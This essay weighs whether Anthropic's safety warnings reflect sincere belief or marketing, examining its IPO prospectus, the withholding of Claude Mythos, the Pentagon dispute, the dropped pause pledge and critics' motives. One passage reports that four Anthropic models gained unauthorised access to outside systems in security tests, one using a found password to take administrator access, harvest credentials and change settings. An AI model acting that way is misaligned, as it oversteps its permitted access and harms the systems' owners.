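Both readings are right, because they use different comparisons. Anthropic's prospectus is extreme compared with other companies' prospectuses, but subdued for a company whose chief executive thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity. The advertising version is about what a company chooses to emphasise to buyers, so the comparison with Anthropic's other statements matters more, and it counts somewhat against that version. The company instead promoted capability to investors, and Mowshowitz describes self-improving AI as the core of its business plan.

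American companies can be sued for leaving a known risk out of a prospectus, which complicates the test. Before the filing, The State of AI predicted that strong wording would help plaintiffs and short sellers, while weak wording would leave a serving Anthropic researcher publicly contradicting the company. A prospectus written under that pressure may be weak evidence of how the company wanted investors to feel, and its length is even weaker evidence. Mills counted 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but also 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing firm not generally associated with catastrophic risk.

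Investors may not value a company more for worrying about safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to pay less for the shares, whereas Merchant thinks the ethical image has raised the company's value. Anyone who relies on either effect should say how large they expect it to be.

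### Withholding Claude Mythos

Warnings cost a company little money, so decisions that cost it more should be better evidence, provided the cost exceeds the gain that the theory allowed for in advance. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic let a limited group of organisations use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

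OpenAI set a precedent in February 2019, when Amodei was a research leader there. It withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, which is evidence that the warning was sincere. But it set up its for-profit arm a month after the announcement and received $1 billion from Microsoft that summer, so proponents of the marketing theory can cite the case too.

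By withholding Mythos, Anthropic gave up whatever the public would have paid for it, which may not have been much. The company acknowledged in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need, and if it could not have served a large new model to everyone, it lost little by withholding it. The possible gain was much larger. At the February valuation, publicity that raised the company's value by 1% would have been worth $3.8 billion to its shareholders.

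Anthropic's value rose afterwards, to $965 billion by June and $1.5 trillion at the November share sale, but its revenue grew about as fast. The blog longform.social put annualised revenue at $19 billion in March, which makes the February valuation about 20 times revenue. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, or $67 billion a year, which makes the November valuation about 22 times revenue. These figures are rough, but they suggest that an air of menace contributed little to the rise in value, unless it also brought in customers.

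The warning about hacking had some substance, whatever the motive. Anthropic later disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed the system's settings.

The decision to withhold Mythos therefore fits both explanations fairly well. It would be stronger evidence of caution if Anthropic had written down beforehand which capabilities would lead it to withhold a model, and had spare computing power when it withheld Mythos. Evidence that it released similar models as soon as it had enough chips, with no better safeguards, would favour the commercial explanation.

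### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. These rulings concern the government's conduct and don't establish why Anthropic refused.

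Anthropic's customer terms already restricted such uses, so its objection predated the dispute. The Pentagon had also threatened the designation before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the company's leaders knew they were risking more than their Pentagon contract. That contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of a year's revenue at the March rate. The designation could cost far more, because companies that work for the Pentagon might have to stop using Claude.

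In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and that customers might delay purchases or buy elsewhere. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its views on safety could lead to investigations and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, and that it expected to keep speaking out. Lawyers have reason to list many possible risks in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show what the company expected in February.

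The refusal may also have benefited Anthropic. Claude subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, according to longform.social, and some people may have subscribed because they admired the refusal. Many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety movement and might have left if the company had given in. Merck's chief executive gave a similar reason for donating a drug.

A theory that Anthropic acted for revenue over the next year or two predicts that it would have accepted the terms, so the refusal is stronger evidence against that theory than the decision about Mythos is. A theory about long-run reputation fits the refusal only if the company's leaders expected admirers and loyal staff to be worth more than the American government's goodwill. Documents from February could show whether anyone made that estimate.

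### Dropping the promise to pause

That same month, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. In the original 2023 version, it had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. The revision dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic had an obvious financial reason. According to Mowshowitz, it claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself, and a long pause would make that harder. The company argues that slowing down needs to happen across the industry. That could be true, but it would have been just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Its models had since become much more capable, so the promise was more likely to constrain the company.

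This is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic puts safety before its commercial position regardless of what its rivals do. It is weaker evidence that its leaders don't believe in the danger, since someone who believed in it but thought pausing alone was useless would also drop the promise. Mowshowitz notes that the company will let outside evaluators into its operations without waiting for its rivals, which is at least a small burden it is willing to take on alone.

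The revision also fits poorly with the marketing theory. If a reputation for safety attracts investors, it seems unwise to abandon a well-known safety promise nine months before selling shares. A defender of the theory could reply that a promise is good marketing only while keeping it requires no sacrifice. If so, the company will keep the promises that are easy to keep and drop each difficult one shortly before it would have to act on it. Anyone could check this prediction against the policy's revision history and the test results of the models that Anthropic was training at the time.

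### The critics and their motives

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion.

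Some of these charges can be checked without knowing anyone's motives, and the one about weakened pledges is accurate. The charge about branding is an incentive theory. The signatories also accuse Anthropic of trying to amass power "in the name of the greater good", which is a different motive from money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives some support to a theory about control. It describes a special share, held by a company belonging to the seven founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no economic rights. But founders who wanted to protect the company's mission from shareholders would also want that share.

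Some of the critics have interests of their own. The signatories include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes openly available AI models, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company. The organisers released the statement when it would get the most attention. If we treated timing and financial interest as proof of insincerity, we would have to dismiss the statement along with Amodei's essays. Many other signatories are mathematicians, philosophers and novelists with no evident stake in a rival, and the accuracy of the charge about pledges doesn't depend on who made it.

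However, the thousand signatories can agree that Anthropic is behaving badly while holding incompatible theories of why, so their signatures should not be counted as a thousand pieces of evidence for any one theory. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Presumably, some think Anthropic believes its warnings and is reckless to continue, and others think the warnings are exaggerated.

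Anthropic's reply makes its motives harder to test. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially. If that strategy works, caution will be profitable, and Anthropic's cautious decisions will look the same whether it cares about safety or money. Evidence about its motives will have to come from decisions where caution loses the company business.

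### Tests that could decide the matter

Researchers could start by improving the fundraising test. They would collect every public statement about danger by the leaders of several AI companies, remove the dates and names, have readers rate how alarming each one is, and only then compare the ratings with the dates of funding rounds. Anthropic's share sale is close to a natural experiment, with OpenAI, which has not yet sold shares to the public, as the comparison. If warnings are mainly for raising money, Anthropic's should become milder than OpenAI's now that it has $81 billion more. The test isn't clean, because Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and will need to raise more.

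Lobbying can show whether companies want rules that hurt their rivals. In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have covered Anthropic and its largest competitors but hardly any start-ups, so a company that wanted to burden smaller rivals had little to gain from it. Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the bill's enforcement, then told the governor that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. A company that feared catastrophe might be expected to ask for stronger enforcement. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety legislation.

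A fuller test would compare each proposal that a company's leaders make in public with what its lobbyists request while legislators draft a bill on the subject. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay about how slowly politics responds to AI, contains such proposals. If the lobbyists regularly oppose what the chief executive recommends, the public warnings are probably for show. If they ask for rules that would cost their own company more than its rivals, that would be hard to explain under any version of the marketing theory.

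Internal records would be the most direct evidence, mainly because they could show whether executives describe the same danger to each other as they do in public. Private estimates far below the public ones would strongly support the marketing theory, while private estimates as high or higher would count heavily against it. It would also help to know whether sales or investor relations staff edited the warnings, and whether anyone forecast how the warnings would affect revenue.

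Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made Brockman's journal public, and the subscribers' lawsuit may do the same for the messages executives exchanged around 12 September. Because lawyers choose the pages that help their side, a researcher would do better to ask for every message on the subject from a fixed period, such as the month before each warning.
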